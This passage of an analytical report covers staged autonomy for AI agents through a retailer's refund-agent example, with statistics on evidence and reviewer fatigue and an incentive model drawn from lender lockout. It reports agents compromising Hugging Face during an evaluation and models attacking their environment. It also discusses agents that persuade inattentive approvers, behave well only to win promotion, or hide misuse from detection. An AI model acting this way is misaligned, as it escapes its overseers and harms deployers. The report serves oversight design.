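Under this method, a harder test can produce a certificate for less autonomy, which is the wrong way round for a document meant to set an upper limit. Suppose an agent completes 85% of tasks alone and 92% when someone is available to approve its actions. It is a level 5 agent if the pass mark is 80% but a level 4 agent if the pass mark is 90%, although it acts alone just as readily in both cases.

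A certificate also doesn't show that the agent is safe. An agent that always asks before paying may ask to pay the wrong amount, and a tired clerk may agree. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so after a simple approval, and conclude that the two carry similar risks.

A certificate couldn't justify moving the refund agent from stage 2 to stage 3, because the clerk's role is the same at both. Stage 4 adds a tool for changing accounts, so the developer would probably have to renew the certificate before the retailer could rely on it there.

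### Access staged by user at OpenAI

OpenAI has opened access to some of its models' functions in stages, based on who is using them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability can help defenders repair systems or criminals break into them.

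OpenAI released Astra to ordinary customers in a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. It gave the full functions first to a small group of testers, which according to Fortune (2026) included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to see how the model performed with these testers before extending access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

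OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue, the starting point for most defenders, offers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards. Red offers models trained specially for security work to users whose authorised work includes writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

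OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and it monitors users afterwards. It also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase or commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access. After approval, the extra functions are off by default, and the customer's administrators turn them on for particular staff or projects.

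By late November 2026, access to Astra was narrower than the September plan had suggested. Under OpenAI's access rules, Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also had Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, required Red approval, which individuals couldn't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model introduced on November 5, required a separate approval on top of Red.

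These restrictions also keep some honest users out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

In this arrangement, OpenAI moves the user to the next stage. The same model can refuse one customer's request and carry out another's without having improved. Identity checks help establish that a person has legitimate work to do, but they are not evidence that the agent will keep to that work.

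*Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks. In July, agents running a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Verifying the user wouldn't have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI. OpenAI relies on training, testing and monitoring to reduce the risk of unauthorised actions. One later test gave models very hard security tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

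The retailer could also mistake trust in a customer for trust in the agent. If it allows larger refunds for customers who have proved their identity and shopped there for five years, it will probably see less customer fraud, but the agent could still refund one of those customers twice.

### Who may authorise a promotion

Neither *The Digital Apprentice* nor Larsen and Moghaddam's design lets an agent promote itself. In the latter, agents can't edit the records that set their level of authority for each skill. A program with fixed rules may lower a level after a severe failure, but only a person can raise one. When an agent tries to act, ordinary code outside the model checks its level against a verified copy of the record. Without this separation, an agent could bypass every release condition by changing one line, either on its own or because a customer had hidden an instruction in a complaint.

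An agent may still influence a decision it can't make. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. If a manager relies on the agent's own weekly summary to decide whether to promote it, the agent is partly assessing itself. The manager should instead use evidence from the payment system and the clerks' reviews.

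Who opens the next stage matters because Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how a skill should move up a level after good results. They mainly measure a trial's success by how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, and check this against how often performance worsens or the company has to reverse a change. A manager whose bonus depended on that measure would be tempted to promote a skill early. So would a clerk who faces ten hours of checking a day at stage 1, or a developer that charges for each refund the agent handles.

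The retailer should give the decision to someone who is accountable for the losses, such as its head of payments, and let the clerks put objections on record. That person needs enough time and information to refuse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an outcome they have no meaningful control over. A manager who signs whatever a dashboard recommends is close to that position. The refund schedule has only four promotions, compared with perhaps 200 approvals a day at stage 1, so the head of payments can spend a full morning on each.

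### Combined conditions for the refund agent

The move to stage 1 needs the least evidence, because a clerk still approves every refund. The retailer should require every condition in a table row before promoting the agent. A larger deposit shouldn't make up for a poor record, because a deposit covers only financial losses.

| Promotion | Earliest date | Contract terms | Monitoring | Track record | Who decides |
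|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 to 1 | After two weeks of drafting | None beyond the supply contract | A log of every draft and every correction | Clerks send most drafts unchanged | Customer service manager |
| Stage 1 to 2 | 30 days after the last refund counted | Developer covers wrong refunds up to $16,000 | Tested alarms, and a clerk available for next-day review | Few corrections, and clerks catch planted errors | Head of payments |
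| Stage 2 to 3 | 30 days after the last refund counted | Developer's cover rises to $80,000 | The monitor catches planted faults, and a clerk reviews every refund above $200 | Accurate small refunds, and accurate drafts of larger ones | Head of payments |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 30 days after the last refund counted | Customers verify their identity before an account change | An alarm when a refund follows an account change | Accurate drafts of account changes, and resistance to deliberate attacks | Head of payments and head of security |

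## How much evidence a promotion needs

Conditions such as "few corrections" and "accurate small refunds" need numbers before the head of payments can apply them. The calculations below assume an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't adapt its behaviour to the test. An agent that behaves well in order to be promoted needs separate treatment.

### Counting error-free refunds

Suppose the agent gets a share r of its refunds wrong, and each refund is an independent draw at that rate. The chance that n refunds in a row are all correct is then (1 − r)^n. To rule out an error rate of r with 95% confidence, the retailer needs a clean run so long that an agent with that error rate would produce it no more than 5% of the time. It needs the smallest n for which

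(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r). For an error rate of 1%, that is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the retailer needs 299 error-free refunds. For an error rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At stage 2 a clerk reviews 20% of about 200 refunds a day, or about 40.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free reviews needed | Days at 40 a day | Daily loss at that rate, $50 refunds | Daily loss at that rate, $500 refunds |
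|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 8 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 15 | $50 | $500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | $10 | $100 |

The retailer can use the last two columns, which assume 200 refunds a day, to choose r. At stage 2, an error rate of 1% costs up to $100 a day, and no daily cap will stop a loss that slow. To keep the loss at $100 a day when refunds can reach $500, the retailer has to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, which takes 75 days of clean reviews. The 30-day wait for late complaints brings the time before promotion to at least 105 days. If the clerk read all 200 refunds each day, the 75 days would fall to 15, but the 2,995 reviews would still take about 150 hours in total, at three minutes each.

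Many deployers ask for far less. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the same formula to criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper bound on the error rate, not the chance that the next action is wrong, which would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every error rate seemed equally likely at the start. The test is too short, because an agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong would still pass it about 6% of the time.

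Taneja and Weber let the operator choose a tolerable failure rate for each class of action. They suggest 10% for editing documentation, which needs 29 clean approvals, and 2% for changing business logic, which needs 149. For 13 of their 33 classes, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, no number of approvals is enough, because the actions can't be undone however good the agent's record is.

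### Reviewers who miss errors

The formula assumes that the clerk finds every error. Suppose the clerk instead catches half of the wrong refunds and never flags a correct one. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the clerk flags 0.5% of the refunds reviewed. The chance that 299 reviews all appear clean is then 0.995^299, or 22%, rather than the 5% risk the retailer thought it was accepting.

If the clerk catches a share c of errors, the condition becomes (1 − cr)^n ≤ 0.05. If the clerk catches half the errors, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 598 reviews, or 15 days. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 5,990 reviews, or 150 days.

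The retailer can estimate c by planting errors, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the clerk finds 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At the low end, the retailer would need about 1,100 reviews to rule out a 1% error rate. The correction also assumes that the clerk could catch any kind of error. If nobody can recognise an impostor from the claim form, the catch rate for impostors is zero, and more reviews won't help.

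Assuming that a reviewer catches half of errors may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people supervising Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. To rule out a 1% error rate, a clerk who caught 13.6% of errors would need to do about 2,200 reviews without finding one, which would take eight weeks.

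Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects. A refund clerk whose whole job is checking may well do better, but the drop over a session is a reason to plant errors both early and late in the shift.

### Approval rates as evidence

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Those commands may all be fine, or people may be approving them out of habit, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

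How much evidence a reviewer's approval provides depends on how much more often they approve correct work than incorrect work. Suppose a clerk approves 97% of correct refunds and 86% of incorrect ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a refund is correct by only 0.97 / 0.86, or about 1.13. If the clerk approved just 10% of the incorrect ones, the same approval would multiply the odds by 9.7.

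Approval rates can also rise with the reviewer's experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

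The agents' code may have improved, since all four main agents in the data received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They favour habituation because they would expect reviewers who had only gained confidence to keep inspecting as closely. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so this argument isn't decisive.

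Interviews and experiments suggest other reasons to distrust approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond what they had asked for, depending on how the experiment let them set permissions.

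The retailer can make approvals more informative by changing what the clerk sees. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan gives them something to disagree with. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on approving agents' actions and attributes most of the reduction in unsafe approvals to simply showing reviewers the relevant evidence. The clerk should therefore see the order, the photo and any earlier refunds beside the agent's decision. Sending the clerk fewer routine cases may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited pool that harmless requests use up, though it didn't test this on people.

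Taneja and Weber point out another weakness in a record built while someone approves each action. The clean cases are the ones that a person let through, so they measure the agent and the reviewer together, and the promotion then removes the reviewer. At stage 1 the retailer should at least score each refund as the agent first proposed it, before the clerk corrects anything.

### Stopping early

The 5% figure holds only if the retailer fixes the number of reviews before the test starts. If it instead restarts the count after every error and promotes the agent after 299 clean reviews in a row, an agent with a 1% error rate will eventually be promoted. This takes about 1,920 reviews on average, or 48 days.

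Taneja and Weber propose a rule of this kind. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59 consecutive clean ones, and they present this as the rule's burden on the operator. It is also the average number of approvals an agent with that unacceptable failure rate needs to qualify by luck.

Allowing a fixed number of errors works better than restarting the test after an error. If the retailer decides in advance to review 473 refunds and accept at most one error, an agent with a 1% error rate still has no more than a 5% chance of passing. The longer test also fails fewer good agents. An agent with a 0.1% error rate fails the 299-refund test 26% of the time, but fails this one only 8% of the time. An agent that fails should go back to whoever can find and fix the cause, because retesting an unchanged agent gives it another chance to pass by luck.

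Testing many skills separately creates the same problem. If the retailer divides refunds into twenty skills and the agent has a 1% error rate on each, the chance that at least one skill passes its 299-refund test is about 64%.

### Errors that come together, and errors that cost more

If five copies of the agent run the same model with the same instructions, their results aren't independent, because a badly worded returns policy will mislead all five. Similar claims can also succeed or fail together. Suppose the 299 reviews consist of 30 groups of about ten near-identical claims, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The retailer then has 30 independent results, which rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

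The retailer should also spread its reviews across weeks, products and known disruptions, even if it could finish all 299 sooner. An agent with a 1% error rate might get everything wrong on one day in a hundred, perhaps when the carrier's tracking page is down. Eight days of reviews would have a 92% chance of missing that day.

An average can also hide rare, expensive errors. Suppose one claim in a thousand involves a gift card, and the agent gets all of them wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.1%, and a random sample of 299 refunds has a 74% chance of containing no gift-card claims. If each mistake costs $500, the retailer can lose as much money as it would from a 1% error rate on $50 refunds. The retailer should therefore test expensive or unusual claims separately and choose an acceptable loss for each group.

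### The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*

*The Digital Apprentice* states its batch rule for track records as an equation. It calls each batch of N outputs a window, W, and writes ρ(W) for the share of them that a person had to correct. The agent moves up from tier Lᵢ when the following holds:

Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬Scorer ∨ Q1) ∧ (H = 1)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The terms are:

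- C1, net improvement: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), with k = 3. The current correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, low residual correction: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr. The current correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Q1, the scorer gate: at least a share p of the outputs in the current window have a quality score Q(x) of τ or more. This applies only if the deployer has a validated scorer.
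- H = 1: a person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and there is a record of it.

The rule covers promotions from isolated drafts to drafts that a person approves, and from there to independent work under monitoring. For the refund agent, the second promotion corresponds to the move from stage 1 to stage 2. The rule has no tier that corresponds to a higher refund limit.

The equation sets no minimum for N. With a window of 20 outputs and a ceiling of 5%, an agent with one correction meets C2, but its true error rate could be as high as 21.6% at the same 95% confidence. The retailer would need to choose N and the ceiling together, using the calculations above.

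C1 is the weaker condition, because a falling correction rate doesn't establish that the current rate is low enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, argues against basing safety decisions on extrapolated trends in how often the system disengages. C1 doesn't involve extrapolation, but a manager looking at three improving windows could easily extrapolate from them.

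*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja) doesn't test its promotion rule on a real deployment. Its proof of concept used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had one language model score another's answers. The mean score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on a new topic and recovered when the system changed its approach. The experiment included no promotion decisions, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

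Their later paper, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, did test a live agent, but only to see whether a gate would stop forbidden actions. The gate stopped the agent in all 23 cases where it attempted one. This is useful evidence about enforcement, but the test didn't measure whether agents that earn promotion go on to behave well.

Other papers endorse the same principle without supplying that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements on the basis of demonstrated performance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. The system still requires approval for every submission, and relaxing that requirement would take evidence that it works reliably without human correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises most teams to keep most consequential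 actions below full autonomy for now, because the evidence is limited and specific to each action.

### Why a stage 2 record is weak evidence about stage 3

Suppose the agent completes 2,995 refunds without error at stage 2, all for $50 or less. These include none of the larger claims, which are harder to judge and more tempting to fraudsters. Promotion also gives the agent new actions. It never overpaid anyone by $300 at stage 2, but the payment system would have blocked any attempt to do so.

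Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a formal account of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They call the acts available to an agent its *reach*, and argue that greater reach changes which problems the agent meets as well as how it can respond. Someone deciding whether to delegate therefore has to consider the problems the agent will face, which may differ from the ones they would have faced themselves. They also argue that trusting an agent with any problem requires near-perfect alignment, while trusting it with one kind of problem can be rational even if its values differ somewhat from the delegator's. A good record on small refunds can support trusting the agent with more of them, but the retailer needs to make the case again for large ones.

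Research on self-driving cars suggests how much an old record might count in a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a car completes 200 scenarios without failure in a new operating environment. Calculated confidence in its safety is 0.844 with no earlier record, and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment. Adding more old scenarios beyond those 1,000 increases confidence by almost nothing, but adding new ones continues to increase it.

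The example assumes the new environment is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. Promotion to stage 3 moves the refund agent into a harder environment, so its old record should probably count for less than the car's.

### Gathering evidence about the next stage

The retailer can raise the limit in smaller steps, such as from $50 to $100, then to $200, and only later to $500. Each new range includes the claims the agent already handles, so if errors rise, the clerk can check whether they come from the larger claims or from a problem that also affects the small ones.

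A statistical argument supports short steps. If every error rate seems equally likely at the start, an agent that has completed n refunds without an error has a chance of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) of completing the next m without one. After 299 error-free refunds, that is 88% for the next 40 but only 50% for the next 300. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a more cautious version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues. The method ties each stage of a vehicle's deployment to a conservative estimate of the vehicle's chance of operating without failure over a limited period ahead. Safe operation during that period then supports the next estimate.

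But larger claims are rarer, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. If the retailer gets ten claims a day between $50 and $100 and the clerk reads a fifth of them, 299 reviews take 150 days. If the clerk reads all ten, they take 30 days.

Deliberately hard cases can reveal problems that rarely arise in ordinary claims. The retailer could give the agent a photo that appeared in an earlier claim, an order that a clerk had already partly refunded, or a complaint containing a hidden instruction. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar approach for coding agents, which would qualify for more autonomy on a class of tasks partly by their scores on a fixed test set. A fixed set makes results comparable, but the retailer should also add new cases because the developer may have tuned the agent to the old ones. It should exclude the results on hard cases when estimating the ordinary error rate, because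 those cases aren't a random sample of claims.

The retailer can also test stage 3 without paying any claims. It gives the agent real claims of up to $500 and a copy of the payment system that accepts instructions but sends no money. A clerk decides each claim before seeing the agent's answer, so the agent can't influence the decision it is compared with. The agent should go through the whole process with its usual tools, because asking it what it would do can produce a misleadingly cautious answer.

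### When an agent should ask first

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests that difference with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. In one pair, the proposed action either moves a file to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

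Ten models judged every scenario five times, and Pochampally compared their choices with those of three computer-science students. He then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students more than any other model, asked in 47.5% of judgements and 4.2% of tasks.

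The comparison changed several things at once. Unlike the questionnaire, the tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and the models had to build the action themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't establish why the models asked less, but it is a good reason not to use an agent's questionnaire answers as evidence of what it will do with a payment login.

High agreement with people was also a poor guide to good judgement. To show this, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Wording the question in different but equivalent formats also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

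Explicit rules produced much better results. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested this way scored between 97.3% and 100%, and every error was an unnecessary question. The retailer should therefore write down when the agent must ask, for example before refunding more than $200 or sending money to a card that didn't make the purchase. It can then use matched pairs to check the result, by giving the agent the same claim at $190 and $210.

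The scenarios are synthetic, and the students often disagreed. More than half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something besides the intended feature. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to test an agent than about how often a refund agent would overstep.

### How people extend autonomy in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what people do when nobody sets them a promotion rule, using millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

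Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and users who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The tester experiment Anthropic published six months later is less reassuring about the approvals, though it didn't measure how well people monitor an agent that runs freely.

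Claude Code supplied some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Across the customers' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures may be lower.

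The retailer shouldn't extend autonomy at the same pace as programmers, who can usually test code before releasing it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the activity on agents run by Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which a refund agent might do two hundred times a day.

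## Incentives to repay and incentives to be trustworthy

So far the retailer has used its access schedule to limit losses and collect evidence. A schedule might also influence how the agent behaves, if good conduct brings more access and misconduct ends it. Some lenders already use access to future loans to encourage repayment, and economists have measured how much this affects whether people repay.

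### Loans secured by remote lockout

A bank that lends against a car can seize the car if the borrower stops paying. The threat of seizure gives the borrower a reason to pay, and the bank can sell the car if the borrower still doesn't. Repossession works badly in rural Uganda, where a lender may have to travel a long way to find the borrower and may then discover that the item is broken.

Companies that sell solar power systems to off-grid homes use pay-as-you-go finance. The customer makes a small down payment, takes the system and pays off the rest in frequent small amounts by mobile phone. If a payment is late, the company disables the battery remotely until the next payment arrives. This gives the customer a reason to pay, but the company has nothing to sell because the customer keeps the system even during a lockout.

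In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) tested this in a field experiment with Fenix International, then Uganda's largest provider of home solar systems. Lockout cut the default rate by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. An earlier draft (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2021, revised 2023) reported the increase in the rate of return as 38 points.

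The loans in the experiment were cash for school fees, secured on solar systems that the customers had already paid off. A customer paid a deposit of 50,000 Ugandan shillings (about $13), received 300,000 (about $81), and after a free week owed 3,000 a day for 100 days. Fenix's customers received a text message inviting them to apply. Of the 27,081 who were eligible, 3,300 replied that they were interested, and 1,031 took a loan.

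The researchers randomly divided the interested customers into a control group and three groups with different offers. They offered the *secured* group a loan with lockout and the *unsecured* group the same loan without it. They offered the *surprise* group a loan with lockout, then told those who accepted that the lockout wouldn't apply.

The surprise group helps separate two explanations for better repayment. Lockout might deter people who expect to default from accepting the offer, or it might make the same people repay more. The secured and surprise groups accepted the same offer, so a difference in their repayment should come from the lockout. The surprise and unsecured groups both repaid without lockout, so a difference between them should come from who accepted each offer.

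Both explanations mattered. According to *Do digital technologies offer a better way to loan people money?* (2024), a summary from the journal's publisher, 44% of customers took the secured loan and 51% took the unsecured one. In the draft's figures, 66% of secured borrowers and 47% of unsecured ones had repaid in full after 200 days. About two-thirds of this gap came from changed behaviour, which economists call a reduction in moral hazard, and about a third from selection of better borrowers. The split is rough because the selection effect on its own wasn't statistically significant. Every borrower got the same payment reminders, so lockout probably did more than remind people to pay.

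Lockout alone didn't make the loans profitable. In Gertler and colleagues' draft, the secured loans lost 3.7% a month on average and the unsecured ones lost 6.9%. Fenix's school-fee loans from the year before had earned 5.1% a month. Fenix normally lent 300,000 shillings only to customers who had repaid loans of 100,000 and 200,000, but the experiment dropped that requirement to get a larger sample. The comparison with the earlier loans isn't randomised, but it suggests a lender with an effective lock still benefits from checking the borrower's record.

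### The borrower's condition

In the model behind the experiment, a borrower who can afford a payment makes it if

λv ≥ p

Here v is what the device is worth to the borrower until the next payment, p is the payment, and λ is the share of the device's value that lockout removes. Suppose a household gains 3 a week from its solar system and owes 2. If lockout removes all of the benefit, the household is better off by 1 when it pays. If lockout removes only half, the household loses 1.5 by not paying but saves 2, so it has no reason to pay.

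A borrower may also repay to stay eligible for further loans, since Fenix refused them to people who repaid late. Gertler and colleagues add this as a continuation value, w, so the condition becomes λv + w ≥ p. With the half-effective lock, a w of 1 is enough for the household to pay, because 1.5 + 1 is more than 2. In the surprise group, 40% of borrowers finished within the 120 days that kept them eligible for the next loan, though they faced no lockout. Some may have wanted that loan, and others may have had the money and preferred to settle the debt.

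Lockout creates a *repayment incentive*, a reason to make an observable payment because access otherwise stops. The retailer needs its agent to have a more demanding *trust incentive*, which is a reason to behave well, even when unobserved, because more access may follow.

### The agent's condition

Suppose the refund agent pursues high customer ratings and could raise them by paying claims that the returns policy forbids. Let G be the value of this misuse to the agent, measured by its own goal. The retailer detects the misuse with probability d and then permanently ends the agent's access. Let V be the agent's continuation value, which is what it expects to gain by keeping its present and future access. Let δ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that converts later gains to their value today.

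If the agent complies, it keeps a future worth δV. If it misuses its access, it gets G at once and keeps that future only if the retailer fails to notice, which makes the total G + (1 − d)δV. Compliance is at least as good when

G ≤ dδV

With d = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the agent's choice can change between an early stage and the last one:

In the early stage, G = 10 and V = 40. The agent complies because 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 18, which is more than 10.

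In the last stage, G = 100 and V = 60. The agent misuses its access because 0.5 × 0.9 × 60 = 27, which is less than 100.

The agent has more to lose at the last stage, but it also has far more to gain from misuse and no further promotion to wait for. Better detection wouldn't be enough to change its choice, because even if the retailer caught every misuse, the expected loss would be 54, well below 100. The retailer would have to raise V to about 222, which it may have no way of doing, or use caps to bring G down to 27.

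A detection rate of 0.5 is also optimistic for the refund schedule. At stage 2 a clerk reads 20% of refunds, so if the clerk spots half of the wrong ones among them, d is 0.1 for any single refund. The threat is then worth 3.6 at the early stage, and an agent with G = 10 would misuse its access. Repeated misuse is easier to detect, but the agent also gains more from it.

If d is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the agent has no reason to forgo any gain. The prospect of more access can therefore make an agent behave well while nobody is watching only if the agent thinks someone might find out later. An agent that shares the retailer's purpose would behave well anyway, because it would gain nothing from misuse.

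Wrongful demotions also weaken the incentive. If a compliant agent loses its access by mistake with probability f, the condition becomes G ≤ (d − f)δV. With f = 0.1, the early-stage limit on G falls from 18 to 14.4. A retailer that demotes the agent whenever a customer complains will deter very little, because a compliant agent gets complaints too.

The inequality has the same structure as the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pair of AI models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. In this setup, the auditor has less reason to check once the solver behaves well, because checking takes resources and rarely finds anything. The same could happen to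 the retailer after a few months without detected misuse. If it halved its checks and d fell to 0.25, the early-stage threat would be worth 9, and an agent that had been complying would gain by misuse.

V also includes anything the agent could do with later access, such as misusing it on a larger scale. An agent may therefore comply at stage 2 because it intends to misuse the access it would get at stage 3. This possibility affects how quickly a deployer should promote the agent.

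### How an agent differs from a borrower

Fenix can see whether a customer has paid, and the customer can't disguise a missed payment, so lockout can be automatic. The retailer can see refunds, but some incorrect ones look correct. A threat to withdraw access might lead an agent to hide its misuse better, which would lower d while the retailer's record looked just as clean.

A debt also ends with the last payment, after which Fenix needs nothing more from the customer. The retailer needs correct refunds for as long as it uses the agent, and no number of them entitles the agent to get the next one wrong. If the retailer stops checking after promoting the agent to stage 4, it removes the threat of detection when the agent has the most to gain from misuse.

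The lender's exposure falls with each payment. A customer who has made 50 of the 100 payments owes 150,000 shillings instead of 300,000, so Fenix can lose only half as much and the customer has less to gain by defaulting. The retailer's exposure rises from $16,000 to $80,000 when the agent moves from stage 2 to stage 3, and the agent can gain more by misusing its access. Fenix's increasingly large loans are a closer parallel to promotion, because the lender's exposure also rises with a good record. Unlike a refund cap, though, each of those loans gets smaller as the customer pays it off.

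Borrowers can also miss payments without doing much harm. The median household with a secured loan was locked out on 50 of the first 200 days, and many of these households presumably chose to go without power until they had money. Pay-as-you-go contracts are designed to allow this. In a project comparing pay-as-you-go with a more traditional loan contract, Gertler, Green and colleagues note that the added flexibility gives customers less reason to pay on time. For the lender, a skipped day mostly means a later payment. The retailer can't accept even one day of dishonesty from its agent at stage 3, where the agent could pay out $40,000.

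Good conduct under threat of lockout is weak evidence of good conduct without it, as the surprise group showed for borrowers. Two-thirds of the 19-point gap is about 13 points, so of every 66 secured borrowers who repaid in full, roughly 13 would probably not have done so without lockout. Their payment records looked the same as the other full repayers'. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on the refund agent, so its clean record might depend on the retailer's checks to a similar extent, or not at all.

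Finally, lockout can't make a household pay if it has no money. Similarly, an incentive can't prevent an honest mistake, because an agent that misreads the returns policy doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. Nor will it help much when a hidden instruction in a complaint has convinced the agent that a refund is legitimate. The retailer still needs tests, caps and review for these failures, however much the agent values its access.

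### Whose incentive it is

"The agent has an incentive to behave" can be a loose way of describing an incentive that belongs to someone else.

Suppose the developer charges the retailer a monthly fee and switches the agent off if the fee is late. This is almost the same as the solar contract. It gives the retailer a good reason to pay if the agent is worth more than the fee, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to take more care over refunds.

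The retailer is also the *deployer*. Each promotion saves clerks' time, so the retailer has an incentive to extend trust to the agent whether or not the agent deserves it.

The developer is the most promising target for a trust incentive. It has assets and a reputation, loses fees if the retailer demotes the agent, and can respond by testing and training the agent better. A contract can also screen developers before work begins, as lenders screen borrowers. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026), in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, found that higher-risk borrowers were less likely to accept a loan that required a deposit. Among borrowers who looked equally risky on paper, those who accepted a deposit loan repaid at higher rates. This somewhat supports treating a developer's deposit as a sign of confidence, though a household is judging its own finances, while a developer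 may be badly wrong about its product.

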